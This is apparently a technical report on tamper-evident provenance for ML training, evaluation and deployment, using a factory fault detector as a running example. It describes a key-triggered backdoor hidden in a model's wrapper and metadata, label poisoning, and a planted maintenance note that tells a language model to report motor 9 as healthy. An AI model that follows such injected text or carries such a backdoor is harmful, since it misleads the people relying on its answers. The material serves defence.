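| Model | f2a6…, as in the training record |
| Test set | Merkle root from the preparation record |
| Script and settings | Digest of the script; alarm above a score of 0.7 |
| Predictions | Digest of a file with the model's answer for every test row |
| Results | Faults caught and false alarms, for each motor |
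| Earlier evaluations | Three previous uses of this test set |
| Identity and approval | Run by the machine-learning engineer, approved by the quality manager |

Suppose the June model is poisoned. It catches 95% of the faults on other motors and none on motor 9. The test set has 200,000 rows and 4,000 faults, 400 of them on motor 9. Before the evaluation, the engineer replaces those 400 with faults from other motors:

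| Test set | Faults on other motors | Faults on motor 9 | Faults caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,600 | 400 | 3,420 | 85.5% |
| Swapped | 4,000 | 0 | 3,800 | 95% |

The quality manager expects a score of 95%, so she approves the model. A score of 85.5% would probably have made her ask questions. The test report is accurate for the file the engineer used. She can detect the swap by comparing the root in the evaluation record with the one in the preparation record. The results for each motor would also help, because a test set with no faults on motor 9 looks odd. If she has the stored predictions and the test labels, she can recompute the score without running the model.

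### When the trainer writes the record

These comparisons assume that the entries are true, but the person who writes them could falsify them. The engineer could train on an altered copy of the June data, delete the copy, and enter the root of the approved training set. Every digest in the record would still belong to a real file. If he controls the training job, its signature would also be valid, and the record would satisfy the factory's in-toto layout.

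Earlier stages have some protection against falsified records because several parties take part. Sensors sign readings, technicians sign labels, and an auditor can rerun the cleaning script. Training, however, happens on one computer under one person's control, and repeating it may be expensive. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent the trainer from controlling the record, and these vary widely in cost.

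### A record signed by the trainer

The design with the least overhead has the training job make its own record. The job hashes its inputs, trains the model, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes, as in VAMP's manifests. The hashing and single signature add a few seconds at most for the factory's small files.

The signature protects the record against later changes and lets an investigator hold the engineer to the claim in it if the altered training data turns up. Someone would have to repeat the training with the same data to show that the claim is true. The factory could afford to do this, but few outsiders could repeat the training of a large language model.

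### A worker that writes its own record

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials extends it to datasets, base models and training settings, and the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for these. The accuracy of many such documents depends on the developer who fills them in. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ALOHA, a tool that compiles a bill of materials from the information published with a model on Hugging Face. ALOHA doesn't observe the training, so it can't detect a false account of how the model was trained.

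Their own system, AIBoMGen, trains the model and writes the bill of materials itself:

1. The engineer uploads the data, a starting model and the settings. He can't upload a training script or log in to the machine.
2. A worker downloads the files and trains the model in an isolated container.
3. The worker records the settings and the software environment as it goes.
4. It hashes all the inputs and outputs and lists them in a signed in-toto file.
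5. It writes the bill of materials in CycloneDX format, signs it, and stores it with the model.

AIBoMGen requires trust in whoever runs the platform rather than in the engineer. It signs everything with a single key pair, so anyone who obtains the private key can forge a record for a run that never happened. The factory would gain little if its machine-learning engineer also ran the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a service.

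AIBoMGen restricts users to classification and regression tasks on tables and images, using the TensorFlow library. The factory's detector would fit, but most new research wouldn't. Users could also get around the ban on code, because some model files can contain code that runs when a program opens them. AIBoMGen opens uploaded models in a safe mode inside the container, but its developers acknowledge that this may not always be enough.

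On a computer with a consumer graphics card, producing the record took an average of 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, however long the training lasted, which was 2.9% of a 13.5-second job and 0.2% of a 231-second job. The evidence for security is weaker than the evidence for low overhead. The abstract claims that evaluations show reliable detection of unauthorised changes, but the threat evaluation discusses possible attacks and defences without reporting detection rates. The developers call the system a proof of concept and don't intend it for production. It also can't yet link one bill of materials to another, so the factory model's history would stop at the digest of the vibration model it started from.

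### Training inside an enclave

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, isolates a program from the rest of the computer, so it can protect the record even from the machine's owner. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and the resulting digest is the enclave's measurement. The processor signs this measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A checker who knows the approved software's measurement can compare it with the signed one, and the two will differ if the engineer loaded a modified training program.

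Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, apply this to a whole pipeline. For each stage, Atlas does the following:

1. It hashes every input and checks it against known good values in an append-only log.
2. It checks the measurement of the environment before any work starts.
3. It runs the stage inside the enclave and records what happens to the data, weights and settings.
4. It signs the record, along with the digests of the inputs and outputs, using a key that the enclave generated.
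5. It adds this attestation to the log.

Each attestation also contains the digests of the attestations that came with its inputs. In the factory, with H for the hash function, the chain would look like this:

```
B (base model)  = digests of its data, code and weights
P (preparation) = digests of readings, labels, script, training set, test set
T (training)    = digests of training set, base model, script, model + H(B) + H(P)
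E (evaluation)  = digests of model, test set, test report            + H(T) + H(P)
```

If the data engineer later rewrites P to hide the 300 rows she removed from motor 9, its digest will no longer match the H(P) in T and E. She can't change T to match because she doesn't have the enclave's signing key. A checker that starts from the test report can follow H(T) to the training attestation, then H(P) to the original preparation attestation, and continue as far back as its policy requires.

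Matching only the file digests would be weaker, because two different preparation runs could produce the same training set, one from approved labels and one by copying a finished file. H(P) identifies which run the training job relied on.

Spoczynski and colleagues assume that the cloud provider, the site that stores the models and the model's producer may all cheat, but they trust the log service, the checkers and the hardware. Their design separates the checking software from the software that produces the attestations, but their prototype still runs both in the same container.

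The Atlas paper reports tests that fine-tuned BERT (an older language model) and a model that ranks search results. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in every test, mainly from generating manifests. Caching and parallel checks cut verification time by up to 50% compared with Atlas's own unoptimised version, which doesn't show whether Atlas is faster than other systems. The paper describes these tests as preliminary, and more extensive ones are planned.

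An enclave attestation shows that approved software ran, but nobody recomputes the results to check them. If the approved script has a bug, or a setting that ignores motor 9, the enclave runs it as written and the attestation is still valid.

### Replaying a sample of the updates

Training consists of updates, one for each batch of rows, and a checker can repeat a few of them at random instead of the whole run. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built such a system for language models. For each update, it does the following:

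1. Record a digest of the batch, with compact fingerprints of the model's weights and the optimiser's state. (The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and its state includes running averages from earlier updates.)
2. Perform the update and record the new fingerprints.
3. Compute a number from the record so far, which selects about 1% of updates for checking.
4. If the update is selected, run the declared training program again from the same starting point and compare the results.
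5. Sign the entry, link it to the previous one, and replace the signing key.

The trainer has to commit to the result of each update before learning whether the system will check it, so they can't behave honestly only on the checked updates. The system also measures the size of the compiled training program, because the trainer could otherwise hide a second dataset inside it and leave the declared one unused.

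Saving every weight after every update would take too much time and storage, so the system saves a much smaller fingerprint, which it computes by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix. With exact arithmetic, an edit can leave the fingerprint unchanged only if it alters many weights at once.

Suppose k updates use false data and the system checks each with probability p. Ignoring the negligible chance of a hash collision, the probability that all of them escape is:

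```
(1 - p)^k
```

The factory has 800,000 training rows in batches of 100, which makes 8,000 updates per pass. If the engineer substitutes 2,000 false rows, his chances depend heavily on where he puts them:

| Placement of the false rows | Updates affected | Chance of escaping with 1% checks |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random, one pass | About 1,770 | About 1 in 50 million |
| Packed into 20 batches, one pass | 20 | 82% |
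| Packed into 20 batches in each of five passes | 100 | 37% |

Liu and Sharma spread the false material evenly in their tests, which favours the checker. Under those conditions, the checker was nearly certain to detect sequences that the trainer had substituted, added or removed, in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. If the trainer instead packed the false material into a few batches, the factory could respond by checking more updates. If it checked 10% of updates, 20 false ones would all escape detection 12% of the time.

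The formula works for false data because false data normally changes the optimiser's state, which the replay compares in full. The proven guarantee is much weaker against someone who edits the weights directly, leaves the optimiser's state alone, and designs the edit so that the fingerprint does not detect it. The replay can then detect the edit only by comparing a single randomly chosen weight. Liu and Sharma tried to construct such edits for a model with 100 million weights, and their system detected every altered model they report.

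A program on the trainer's own machine writes and signs the record, so the trust in the training "without trusting the trainer" described in the paper's subtitle depends on that program. Liu and Sharma protect the program with obfuscation and assume that the trainer can't modify it, imitate it or extract its code. Their design also allows a cryptographic proof in place of this assumption, but they chose obfuscation for speed. They describe part of the protection as "best-effort".

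The system added up to 19% to training time and 11% to memory use for a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs. It performed best when training was split across GPUs, because the extra copying could happen while the GPUs exchanged data.

Its records can also help with evaluation, because a checker can search them for a passage of text to find out whether the trainer used test questions as training data. The accompanying public leaderboard can record an evaluation's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't verify the scoring, so an engineer who counts missed faults as caught would still get a valid record.

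### Proving every update

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a kind that the verifier can also check without repeating the computation. For training, the statement would be that a particular procedure produced the model from a particular dataset.

Such proofs are expensive because the prover has to express every calculation in a form that the proof system can check. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning with a small adapter as the natural place to start. The large base model stays fixed, and training changes only some small added matrices. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, take this approach:

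1. Commit. Before training, the trainer publishes digests of the base model, the dataset and a manifest of all the settings.
2. Sample. The software draws each batch from a public seed, so a checker can repeat the draw. Alternatively, it keeps the choice secret and proves that every row belongs to the dataset.
3. Prove. For each update, the trainer produces a proof that the new adapter weights follow from the old ones, the batch and the declared settings.
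4. Aggregate. The software combines these proofs, and then the combined proofs, until one remains.
5. Verify. The checker tests the last proof against the published digests.

The checker has to trust only the cryptography and the software that turns the training rules into a proof, not the trainer or the trainer's computer. The manifest can also include quotas. For example, the factory could limit how many rows each pass takes from any one motor and prove that training stayed within the limit, without revealing the rows.

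When Akgül and colleagues deliberately changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the proof failed at once. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes and took about 181 milliseconds to check. On a server with several high-end GPUs, each update took 16.8 seconds to prove with the smaller of two main adapter sizes and 31.2 seconds with the larger. Even with the smaller adapter, proving 10,000 updates one after another would take about 47 hours, although several machines could share the work. The proofs cover only the adapter's training, not validation.

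These figures need caution because the paper doesn't name the base model and some of its numbers conflict. It gives timings for a pass of 10,000 updates, but a pass through its main dataset of 200,000 examples in batches of 64 takes only 3,125. It also reports that a looser error limit cut proving time by 10.8%, while the times in its table show a cut of about 20%. The figures are plausible as orders of magnitude, but an independent test would be more useful than greater precision.

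A proof can also cover a model's evaluation result without covering its training. In *zkLLMPoT*, the developer commits to a model's weights and proves that the model reaches a claimed value on given evaluation sequences. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* notes that the computation needed for proofs of this kind, with inputs chosen by an auditor, doesn't depend on how many updates the training took.

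This directly addresses the problem of the swapped test set. The factory's insurer could supply the test readings, including faults on motor 9, and the factory could prove the model's score on them without handing over the model. *zkLLMPoT* is for language models, so the factory would need an equivalent for its detector. The proof would not show which data the factory used for training.

### Comparing the approaches

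| Approach | What the checker must trust | What a valid record shows | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer's signature | The trainer and his computer | Who made the claim | No separate test; hashing and one signature |
| AIBoMGen | The platform's operator, software and key | The platform ran its fixed procedure on these files | About 0.4 seconds per job |
| Atlas | The processor, the log service and the checking service | Approved software ran in an enclave on these files | Under 8% more training time |
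| Training Witnesses | The obfuscated program on the trainer's machine | A random sample of updates followed the declared program and data | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | The cryptography and the proof software | Every adapter update followed the declared settings, within an error limit | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per update |

The overheads were measured on different models and machines, so they allow only a rough comparison. The methods also can't be strictly ranked by strength, because Training Witnesses checks some of the arithmetic, which Atlas doesn't, but relies on obfuscated software, while Atlas relies on hardware.

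A restricted worker run by an outside company is probably the best value for the factory. The factory's model is small, its procedure rarely changes, and the main threat is a single insider. A company that trains a secret model on a rented server has more reason to pay for an enclave.

### Accelerators and physical access

Most of the arithmetic in training a large model happens on GPUs or other accelerators, outside the processor's enclave, so a checker needs evidence from each accelerator as well as from the main processor. In 2025, Spoczynski and colleagues listed attestation for accelerators as a remaining difficulty. Atlas protects data on its way between the processor and the GPU, and they expected GPUs with their own enclaves to extend that protection. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had enclaves since the H100, but consumer graphics cards don't have them. If a run uses several servers,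 their enclaves must also verify each other, which Atlas leaves to future work.

Enclaves also offer weaker protection against someone who can open the server. In 2025, researchers demonstrated physical attacks on several widely used enclaves, and some of these attacks could extract the keys that sign attestations. Atlas excludes physical attacks from its threat model. This matters most when the party suspected of cheating owns the building where the server is kept, as the factory does when its insurer is checking it.

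### Training runs that don't repeat exactly

Two untampered runs with the same data, code and seeds can produce slightly different models. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run. One different rounding early in training can change every later update, so the digests of the final models won't match.

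An auditor who repeats the training run and gets a different digest therefore can't tell whether the engineer cheated. Making a run repeatable takes more than fixing the random seeds. Akgül and colleagues also fixed the number of processor threads, chose deterministic GPU settings where available, and turned off the automatic selection of faster methods. The factory's detector may be small enough to train on a single processor thread, which is slow but much easier to repeat exactly.

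AIBoMGen and Atlas mostly avoid the problem of results differing between runs, because they record one run and don't need a second. Systems that check the arithmetic have to allow some difference, and a trainer could try to hide a small change within that allowance. Liu and Sharma prove their fingerprint's guarantee only for exact arithmetic and test the effect of rounding in experiments. Akgül and colleagues convert the weights to a fixed number of digits, approximate some functions, and accept results within a declared error limit. Their method raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, by 2% to 3%.

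### Faithful training on poisoned data

Now suppose the engineer is honest, but technician 2 deliberately labels 2,000 faults on motor 9 as "normal" before anyone computes a digest. The quality manager approves the labels without noticing. The training job reads exactly the approved file, follows the approved settings and produces a model that misses faults on motor 9. The trainer's signature is valid, AIBoMGen lists the right files, Atlas attests to the right software, every replayed update matches, and a zero-knowledge proof of the run would succeed. All of these systems compare the run with its declared inputs, which include the false labels. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that poisoned data in a valid format will evade their system.

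Evaluation may not reveal the false labels either. The cleaning script divides the rows at random, so about 1,600 of the false labels go into the training set and 400 into the test set. The test set then appears to contain 3,600 faults instead of 4,000. The model catches 3,420 of them and misses the 400 on motor 9, but those aren't labelled as faults, so missing them doesn't lower its score. It scores 95%, the same as with the swapped test set, but this time every root matches.

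The quality manager needs a test set that doesn't depend on the technicians' labels. She could build a small one from motors that the maintenance crew has opened and found faulty, with at least a few dozen readings from each, and keep it away from anyone who labels data or trains models. The June model would immediately fail on motor 9. The training record would then help her find the cause by ruling out a swapped dataset or an altered script, so she would go back and check the labels.

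## Records for deployment and prediction

Once the quality manager approves a model, the operations engineer copies it to the server that runs the prediction service. The approval applies only to the file with digest f2a6…, but an intruder could replace that file during the copy or at any time afterwards. The service therefore has to check the model's digest every time it loads the file, and each prediction needs a record of the model and files used to produce it.

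### Checking the model when it loads

The check starts from a deployment record, which the operations engineer signs and the quality manager countersigns. It lists the digests of everything that can change an answer, including the model, the prediction program, its container and the settings file with the alarm threshold of 0.7. The service then takes these steps:

1. Check both signatures on the deployment record, and compare the signers' names with the expected ones.
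2. Confirm that the log holds no newer deployment record.
3. Read each file into memory, compute its digest and compare it with the record.
4. Refuse any file that isn't on the list.
5. Run the copies in memory, without reading the disk again.
6. Log the result.

If the service doesn't search for a newer record, an intruder could restore an old model with known weaknesses, because its signatures are still valid. Many programs reread their settings while running, so the service should repeat the check each time it rereads its settings.

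If a check fails, the service should refuse to load the files and alert someone. Refusal alone would leave the motors unmonitored, which may be what the intruder wants, so the deployment record should name one earlier model as a fallback, which the service checks in the same way. The service shouldn't accept any older model with a valid signature, because an intruder could then damage the new file to make the service load an old one. If the fallback also fails its check, the maintenance crew inspects the motors by hand.

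### One prediction from request to answer

At 06:14:20 on 14 July, sensor 17 measures 97.2 degrees on motor 4 and signs the reading. The gateway forwards it to the prediction service. The June model gives the reading a score of 0.82, so the service raises an alarm.

Suppose the factory has also added a language model that writes a repair note for the crew. It works from a prompt template, which is a fixed text with blanks for the motor and its readings, and from two pages that the service retrieves from the motor manual. The full record looks like this:

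| Field | Entry | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Caller identity | Gateway | Requests from an unknown computer |
| Authentication method | Gateway's certificate | Requests that relied on a weaker method |
| Input digest | 61b7… | A later change to the stored reading |
| Source signature | Sensor 17, reading no. 60,117 | A reading that the sensor didn't produce |
| Model digests | f2a6… (detector), 93ce… (language model) | An unapproved model |
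| Configuration digest | 0c48… | A changed alarm threshold |
| Prompt template digest | b77d… | Altered instructions to the language model |
| Retrieved document digests | Manual pages 212 and 213 | An altered manual page |
| Output digest | d150…, covering the alarm and the note | A later change to the answer |
| Time | 2026-07-14, 06:14:21 UTC | A delayed or backdated prediction |
| Log position | Entry 5,310,442 | A missing or reordered record |

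The caller and the source need separate fields because the gateway's certificate shows only that the gateway sent the message, not which sensor took the reading.

The language model's digest is available only if the factory runs that model itself. If it rents the model from another company, it can record the name and version that the company reports but can't check them.

C2PA describes a signed credential for a model's output that can hold much of the same information, including links to the model's credential, the inputs, the prompt and the time. A customer could check it without access to the factory's log. According to the guidance, a fine-tuning adapter works only with its own base model, so if the factory uses an adapter, it should record the digests of both.

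If the log is unavailable, the service should still send the alarm and add the record later, noting the delay. Otherwise, an intruder could block the alarm by filling the log's disk.

### Forged, replayed and altered inputs

Suppose someone wants to hide the overheating of motor 4. The service can reject several kinds of input by checking the sensor's signature, number and time:

| Attempt | What the service finds | Result |
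|---|---|---|
| An unenrolled sensor reports 58 degrees | Its public key isn't among the 40 on the factory's list | Rejected |
| The gateway changes 97.2 to 57.2 | The signature doesn't match the altered reading | Rejected |
| The gateway resends yesterday's signed reading of 58 degrees | The signature is valid, but the number is 59,284 and the service has already accepted 60,116 | Rejected |
| The gateway holds back the hot reading for an hour | The signature and number are valid, but the time is an hour old | Flagged as late |
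| Someone puts an ice pack on sensor 17 | The signature, number and time are all valid | Accepted |

The service can detect replayed readings by remembering the last number it accepted from each sensor. It must save these numbers to disk, or an intruder could force a restart and then replay old readings. Alternatively, the service can send a fresh random number with each request, which the sensor includes in its signed answer. This works only with sensors that can receive messages.

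The service should raise an alarm when several readings in a row are missing or rejected. Otherwise, an intruder who can't forge a cool reading could still corrupt every hot one, and the service would discard them all without alerting anyone.

Stokes and colleagues let the user check a manifest for the input data as well as the one for the model, but do not require it. Even a mandatory check would accept the reading from the cooled sensor, because the sensor did measure 58 degrees.

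An authenticated person can also add misleading content. Suppose technician 2 logs in with her hardware key and adds a line to the maintenance notes that tells the language model to describe motor 9 as healthy. If the service retrieves that note for a prompt, the model may follow the instruction. The request comes from an authenticated caller, and the digest matches the note as she saved it. The records would help an investigator find her account afterwards, but blocking the instruction would require checking the note's content.

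### Why signing the weights isn't enough

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A signature that covers only the weights can't reveal changes to any other file. In the factory, someone could raise the alarm threshold from 0.7 to 0.99 and silence most alarms while the model's signature stayed valid.

A language model has more such files, including a wrapper, which is a program that builds the prompt and formats the answer, and a metadata file that holds the wrapper's settings. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered answers by modifying both files together, without changing the model. In their scenario, a dishonest developer publishes a genuine model with a modified wrapper and metadata file on a site such as Hugging Face, and other developers copy the whole package.

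The modified wrapper contains a hidden piece of text, the marker. The metadata file contains two values:

```
a = HMAC( secret key, marker )
h = SHA-256( normalised wrapper )
```

An HMAC is a digest that nobody can compute without the secret key. After the model answers, the wrapper computes both values again. If both match the metadata file, the wrapper changes the answer; otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged. Someone who inspects only the metadata file sees two harmless-looking digests. Normalising the wrapper removes comments and extra spaces, so simple reformatting doesn't disable the attack, but almost any other edit does.

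Arif and colleagues tested this on fifteen models, some of which also handle images, using harmless changes such as an added banner. The condition worked correctly every time. This is unsurprising, since it is ordinary program code that runs after the model has finished, and they acknowledge that it hardly depends on the model. They also measured how often the change survived to the final output, with these results for five recent models:

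| Defence | Changes that survived |
|---|---|
| None | 91–100% |
| Scan of the metadata file | 73–80% |
| Scan of the wrapper | 71–78% |
| PromptShield, which flags suspicious text | 68–76% |
| Sigstore signature that leaves out the wrapper and metadata | 75–82% |

The figures fell by 12 to 23 percentage points with Sigstore, which is odd because a signature that doesn't cover the wrapper shouldn't affect what the wrapper does. Arif and colleagues attribute figures below 100% to how each task displays and reads answers, and to filtering by the defences, but neither obviously explains this drop.

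Ordinary testing would probably have missed the attack. Accuracy on six benchmarks changed by less than two percentage points, because the scoring programs extract the answer and ignore the added text. The extra delay averaged less than 0.5%. The wrapper could also add a disclaimer or emphasise part of an answer every time, but it reordered recommendations in only 17% of cases, since many answers contained no list.

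The attack has a practical weakness because the wrapper needs a secret key to compute the HMAC, and the published files don't include it. In the paper's design, the key comes from outside settings available only to whoever wants to activate the change. A developer who only publishes files has no obvious way to put a key on a stranger's computer. He could use a simpler condition that needs no key, but this would be easier to spot. A reviewer who reads the whole wrapper could also notice code that changes answers, even without knowing what triggers it.

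Arif and colleagues say that a signature over the whole package blocks the attack by construction. This is true if the signature comes from the model's original publisher and the checking program expects that publisher's name. But the dishonest developer can sign his own package, including the wrapper. If the factory signs the package as it arrives, its signature will protect the attack, so somebody has to review the wrapper before the factory signs.

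Arif and colleagues also propose a filter that compares the running wrapper with a trusted digest, blocks the wrapper if they differ, and records the result. The filter needs a clean wrapper to compare against, which users of open-source software may not have. It also normalises the code before hashing it, which is risky because this removes the spaces at the start of each line. In Python, those spaces determine which lines belong to a condition, so two programs that behave differently could have the same digest. The factory should hash the exact bytes of the wrapper, even though reformatting will then require a new approval.

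### Predictions that become training data

The crew answers each alarm by pressing "fault" or "false alarm" on a tablet, and the factory uses these answers as labels for the next month's training. Suppose that, to save the technicians time, it also trains on readings that the model classified as normal. Both practices can pass one model's mistakes to the next.

For example, suppose nobody tested the June model on motors that the crew had opened. It goes into service and misses the faults on motor 9. In July, motor 9 produces 300 faulty readings, the model classifies them as normal, and they enter the July training set with that label. In August, the factory discovers technician 2's 2,000 false labels and deletes them. The model's 300 false labels remain, and the rows don't record where those labels came from.

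The link to keep is the log position of the prediction behind each new row:

```
training row -> prediction record -> June model f2a6…
             -> feedback record   -> crew member, answer, time
```

With this link, the factory can list and remove every row that the June model labelled, or every "false alarm" that one person entered. It must then retrain, because deleting a row doesn't change a model that was trained on it. The factory starts each month from the same general vibration model, so it can retrain July's model without the 300 rows. If it had started from June's model, some of June's errors could remain in the weights.

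The European Committee for Standardization's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 on AI logging, also expects organisations to use logs to improve their systems. The draft calls for safeguards against learning from wrong or biased data. It also expects some logs to have identifying details removed before anyone collects them. The factory could still delete one person's feedback later if it replaced the name with a random identifier, but not if it removed the name completely.

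### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and systems connected with certain regulated products in Annex I. A detector that only helps schedule repairs probably isn't high-risk, but one that protects workers from a dangerous machine might be.

| Article | Who it applies to | Duty |
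|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or sell it under their name | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |

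Other laws, especially on personal data, can change the six-month minimum. In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires logging of events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and let the deployer monitor its operation. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, aai-institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends combining a log of predictions with dataset versions and training run identifiers, so that an investigator can work back from an unwanted result.

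Neither Article 12 of the EU AI Act nor the retention rule in Article 19 requires tamper evidence. Their wording doesn't mention hashes, signatures or protection against editing, so a plain text file that the storage administrator can rewrite could satisfy both. This seems a serious omission, because authorities are most likely to ask for the logs after something has gone wrong, when the provider has most reason to change them.

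Technical standards may fill part of the gap. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard numbered prEN 18229-1, interprets traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, well enough for an authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market. This would be hard if the log had no model digest. The draft also has a clause on log protection, so the final standard may require more than the law does. If a possible harm is irreversible, providers would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months.

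The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lists checks for tampering with the log among the things that logging "can include". Its binding rules on security are less specific. The organisation must identify its integrity and confidentiality requirements, and must protect the information in a way that accounts for why different people use the log. A provider could probably follow those rules without a hash chain or a Merkle tree.

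*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither standard was final as of 5 June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and prEN 18229-1 had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the European standard's publication date, which would leave providers about six months before the first deadline. Providers who follow the standard would gain a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

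A complete log of the system can still miss the human part of a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI share, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. In the factory, the prediction record shows that the alarm went off at 06:14, but not whether anyone saw it or whether two crew members each assumed that the other would deal with it. The factory should also log who acknowledged the alarm and what they did.

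### Storing inputs or only their digests

The factory can store each input in full or store only a digest computed with a salt, a secret random value that prevents outsiders from guessing the input. At a million predictions a month, the factory's 100-byte readings take up 100 megabytes, while digests and salts take up 48 megabytes, a saving too small to matter. For a system that examines 2-megabyte photographs, the same number of inputs would take up 2 terabytes a month. Over the six-month minimum, the photographs would take up 12 terabytes, compared with 288 megabytes for digests and salts.

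| Task | Full input | Salted digest only |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a reading someone else kept is the one the service received | Yes | Yes, if the salt survives |
| Run the prediction again | Yes | Only if someone else kept the input |
| Search for similar suspicious inputs | Yes | No, because a tiny difference changes the whole digest |
| Use the input for retraining | Yes | No |
| Limit the harm if the log leaks | No | Yes, while the salts stay secret |

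Digests alone would also not satisfy Article 12 for biometric identification, because the article requires keeping the input data that led to each match. It doesn't require keeping the faces of people who didn't match, so a provider could avoid storing most of them.

The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 warns that logging adds cost and can slow a system down. It lets systems vary how much they log, for example by recording more often during a cyberattack. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, notes that organisations need long-term storage only for logs that the law or a regulator requires them to keep.

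The factory should keep every sensor reading in full, since the readings are small and reveal little about anyone. Keeping full inputs only when the model raises an alarm is a common way to save space, but it would have discarded the inputs for all of the June model's mistakes on motor 9, because the model raised no alarm in those cases. The questions that employees type to the language model are more sensitive, so the factory could keep a salted digest of each one and the full text of a small random sample, with strict limits on who can read that text. But if an employee asks something harmful and the sample misses it, the digest can confirm the wording only if somebody else still has a copy.

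## Using the records to find forged inputs and poisoned data

The factory can use its records to find bad data in two ways. The first is to check whether a digest, signature or signer's name matches the expected one. A mismatch is a definite result, and nobody has to understand the data to find it. The second is to use the records only to group the data, for example by sensor or technician, and then test statistically whether one group makes the model worse. If one does, that is a reason for suspicion, and someone has to follow it up.

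Forged inputs usually fail a signature check, because other equipment can't produce a genuine sensor's signature. A thief who copies sensor 17's private key can produce valid signatures, but the real sensor keeps transmitting too. Eventually, the gateway receives two different readings with the same sequence number and valid signatures, which shows that someone else has the key. The factory can then search its records for every reading signed with that key since it last had reason to trust the key, and keep those readings out of the next training set.

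### 300 changed labels

Poisoned data is harder to find than forged inputs, and how hard depends largely on when the attacker acts. Suppose an attacker changes 300 labels for motor 9 from "faulty" to "normal" in the September data. The cleaning job seals the factory's training set on 4 September by signing its Merkle root.

In one version of the incident, the storage administrator edits the file on the night after the sealing. The training job hashes the rows as it reads them, gets a different root and stops. If the factory kept every digest in the tree, the data engineer can find all 300 altered rows among the 800,000 by comparing fewer than 8,000 digests. She restores the file from a clean copy before any model trains on the false labels.

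In the other version, someone logs in as technician 2 at 23:40 on 2 September and revises the same 300 labels. The next morning, technician 3 checks 200 of the file's million rows, with about a 6% chance of seeing any of the false labels, and approves the file. The cleaning job then seals the false labels into the training set.

| Check | Changed after sealing | Changed before sealing |
|---|---|---|
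| Merkle root of the training set | Differs | Matches |
| Technician 2's signature on the labels | Fails | Passes |
| Rerun of the cleaning script | Output differs from the file | Output matches the file |
| Signer's role in the layout | Fails if the administrator signs the new file | Passes |
| Access events | One write after sealing, or none if she bypassed the server | 300 revisions late at night |

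In the second version, only the access events give an investigator anything to work with:

| | Technician 2's usual revisions | The 300 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 07:00 to 15:00 | 23:40 to 23:46 |
| Authentication method | Hardware key | Password and emailed code |
| Pace | About ten a day | 300 in six minutes |
| Motors | All of them | Motor 9 only |
| Direction | Both ways | All from "faulty" to "normal" |

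This pattern is suspicious but doesn't prove an attack. Technician 2 might have learned that evening that a sensor on motor 9 was badly calibrated, and corrected the whole batch from home. Someone has to ask her and inspect the motor. A more patient attacker with her hardware key could change ten labels a day for 30 days during her normal shift, and the access events would look routine.

### Tracing the labels forward

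Suppose the factory notices the pattern only in late October, after motor 9 fails without an alarm. It now needs to know what the 300 labels affected, so it follows the provenance graph forward:

```
300 revisions       -> September labels -> September training set + test set
September training  -> September model  -> every prediction in October
October predictions -> readings classified as normal -> October training set
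```

The September test report is unreliable too, because the cleaning script put about 60 of the false labels in the test set.

The graph shows everything the labels could have affected, which is far more than they damaged. All of October's million or so predictions came from the September model, including correct alarms on motor 4. If motor 9 has two sensors, about 50,000 of the predictions concern it, and the factory can start with those. It loads the approved fallback model, corrects the labels, retrains, and runs the stored October readings through the new model. The crew can then investigate the cases where the new model and the September model disagree about motor 9. The factory also removes from the October training set any readings that the September model labelled.

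### Filtering training data by source

In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed using provenance to find poisoned data, such as false labels, before training. They knew of no earlier method that filtered training data by provenance. They assume that an attacker can usually control only some of the sources, so the poisoned data tends to come from a few devices or accounts. They group all the data points that share a provenance value, such as the same sensor, account or firmware version, into one segment, then judge each segment as a whole.

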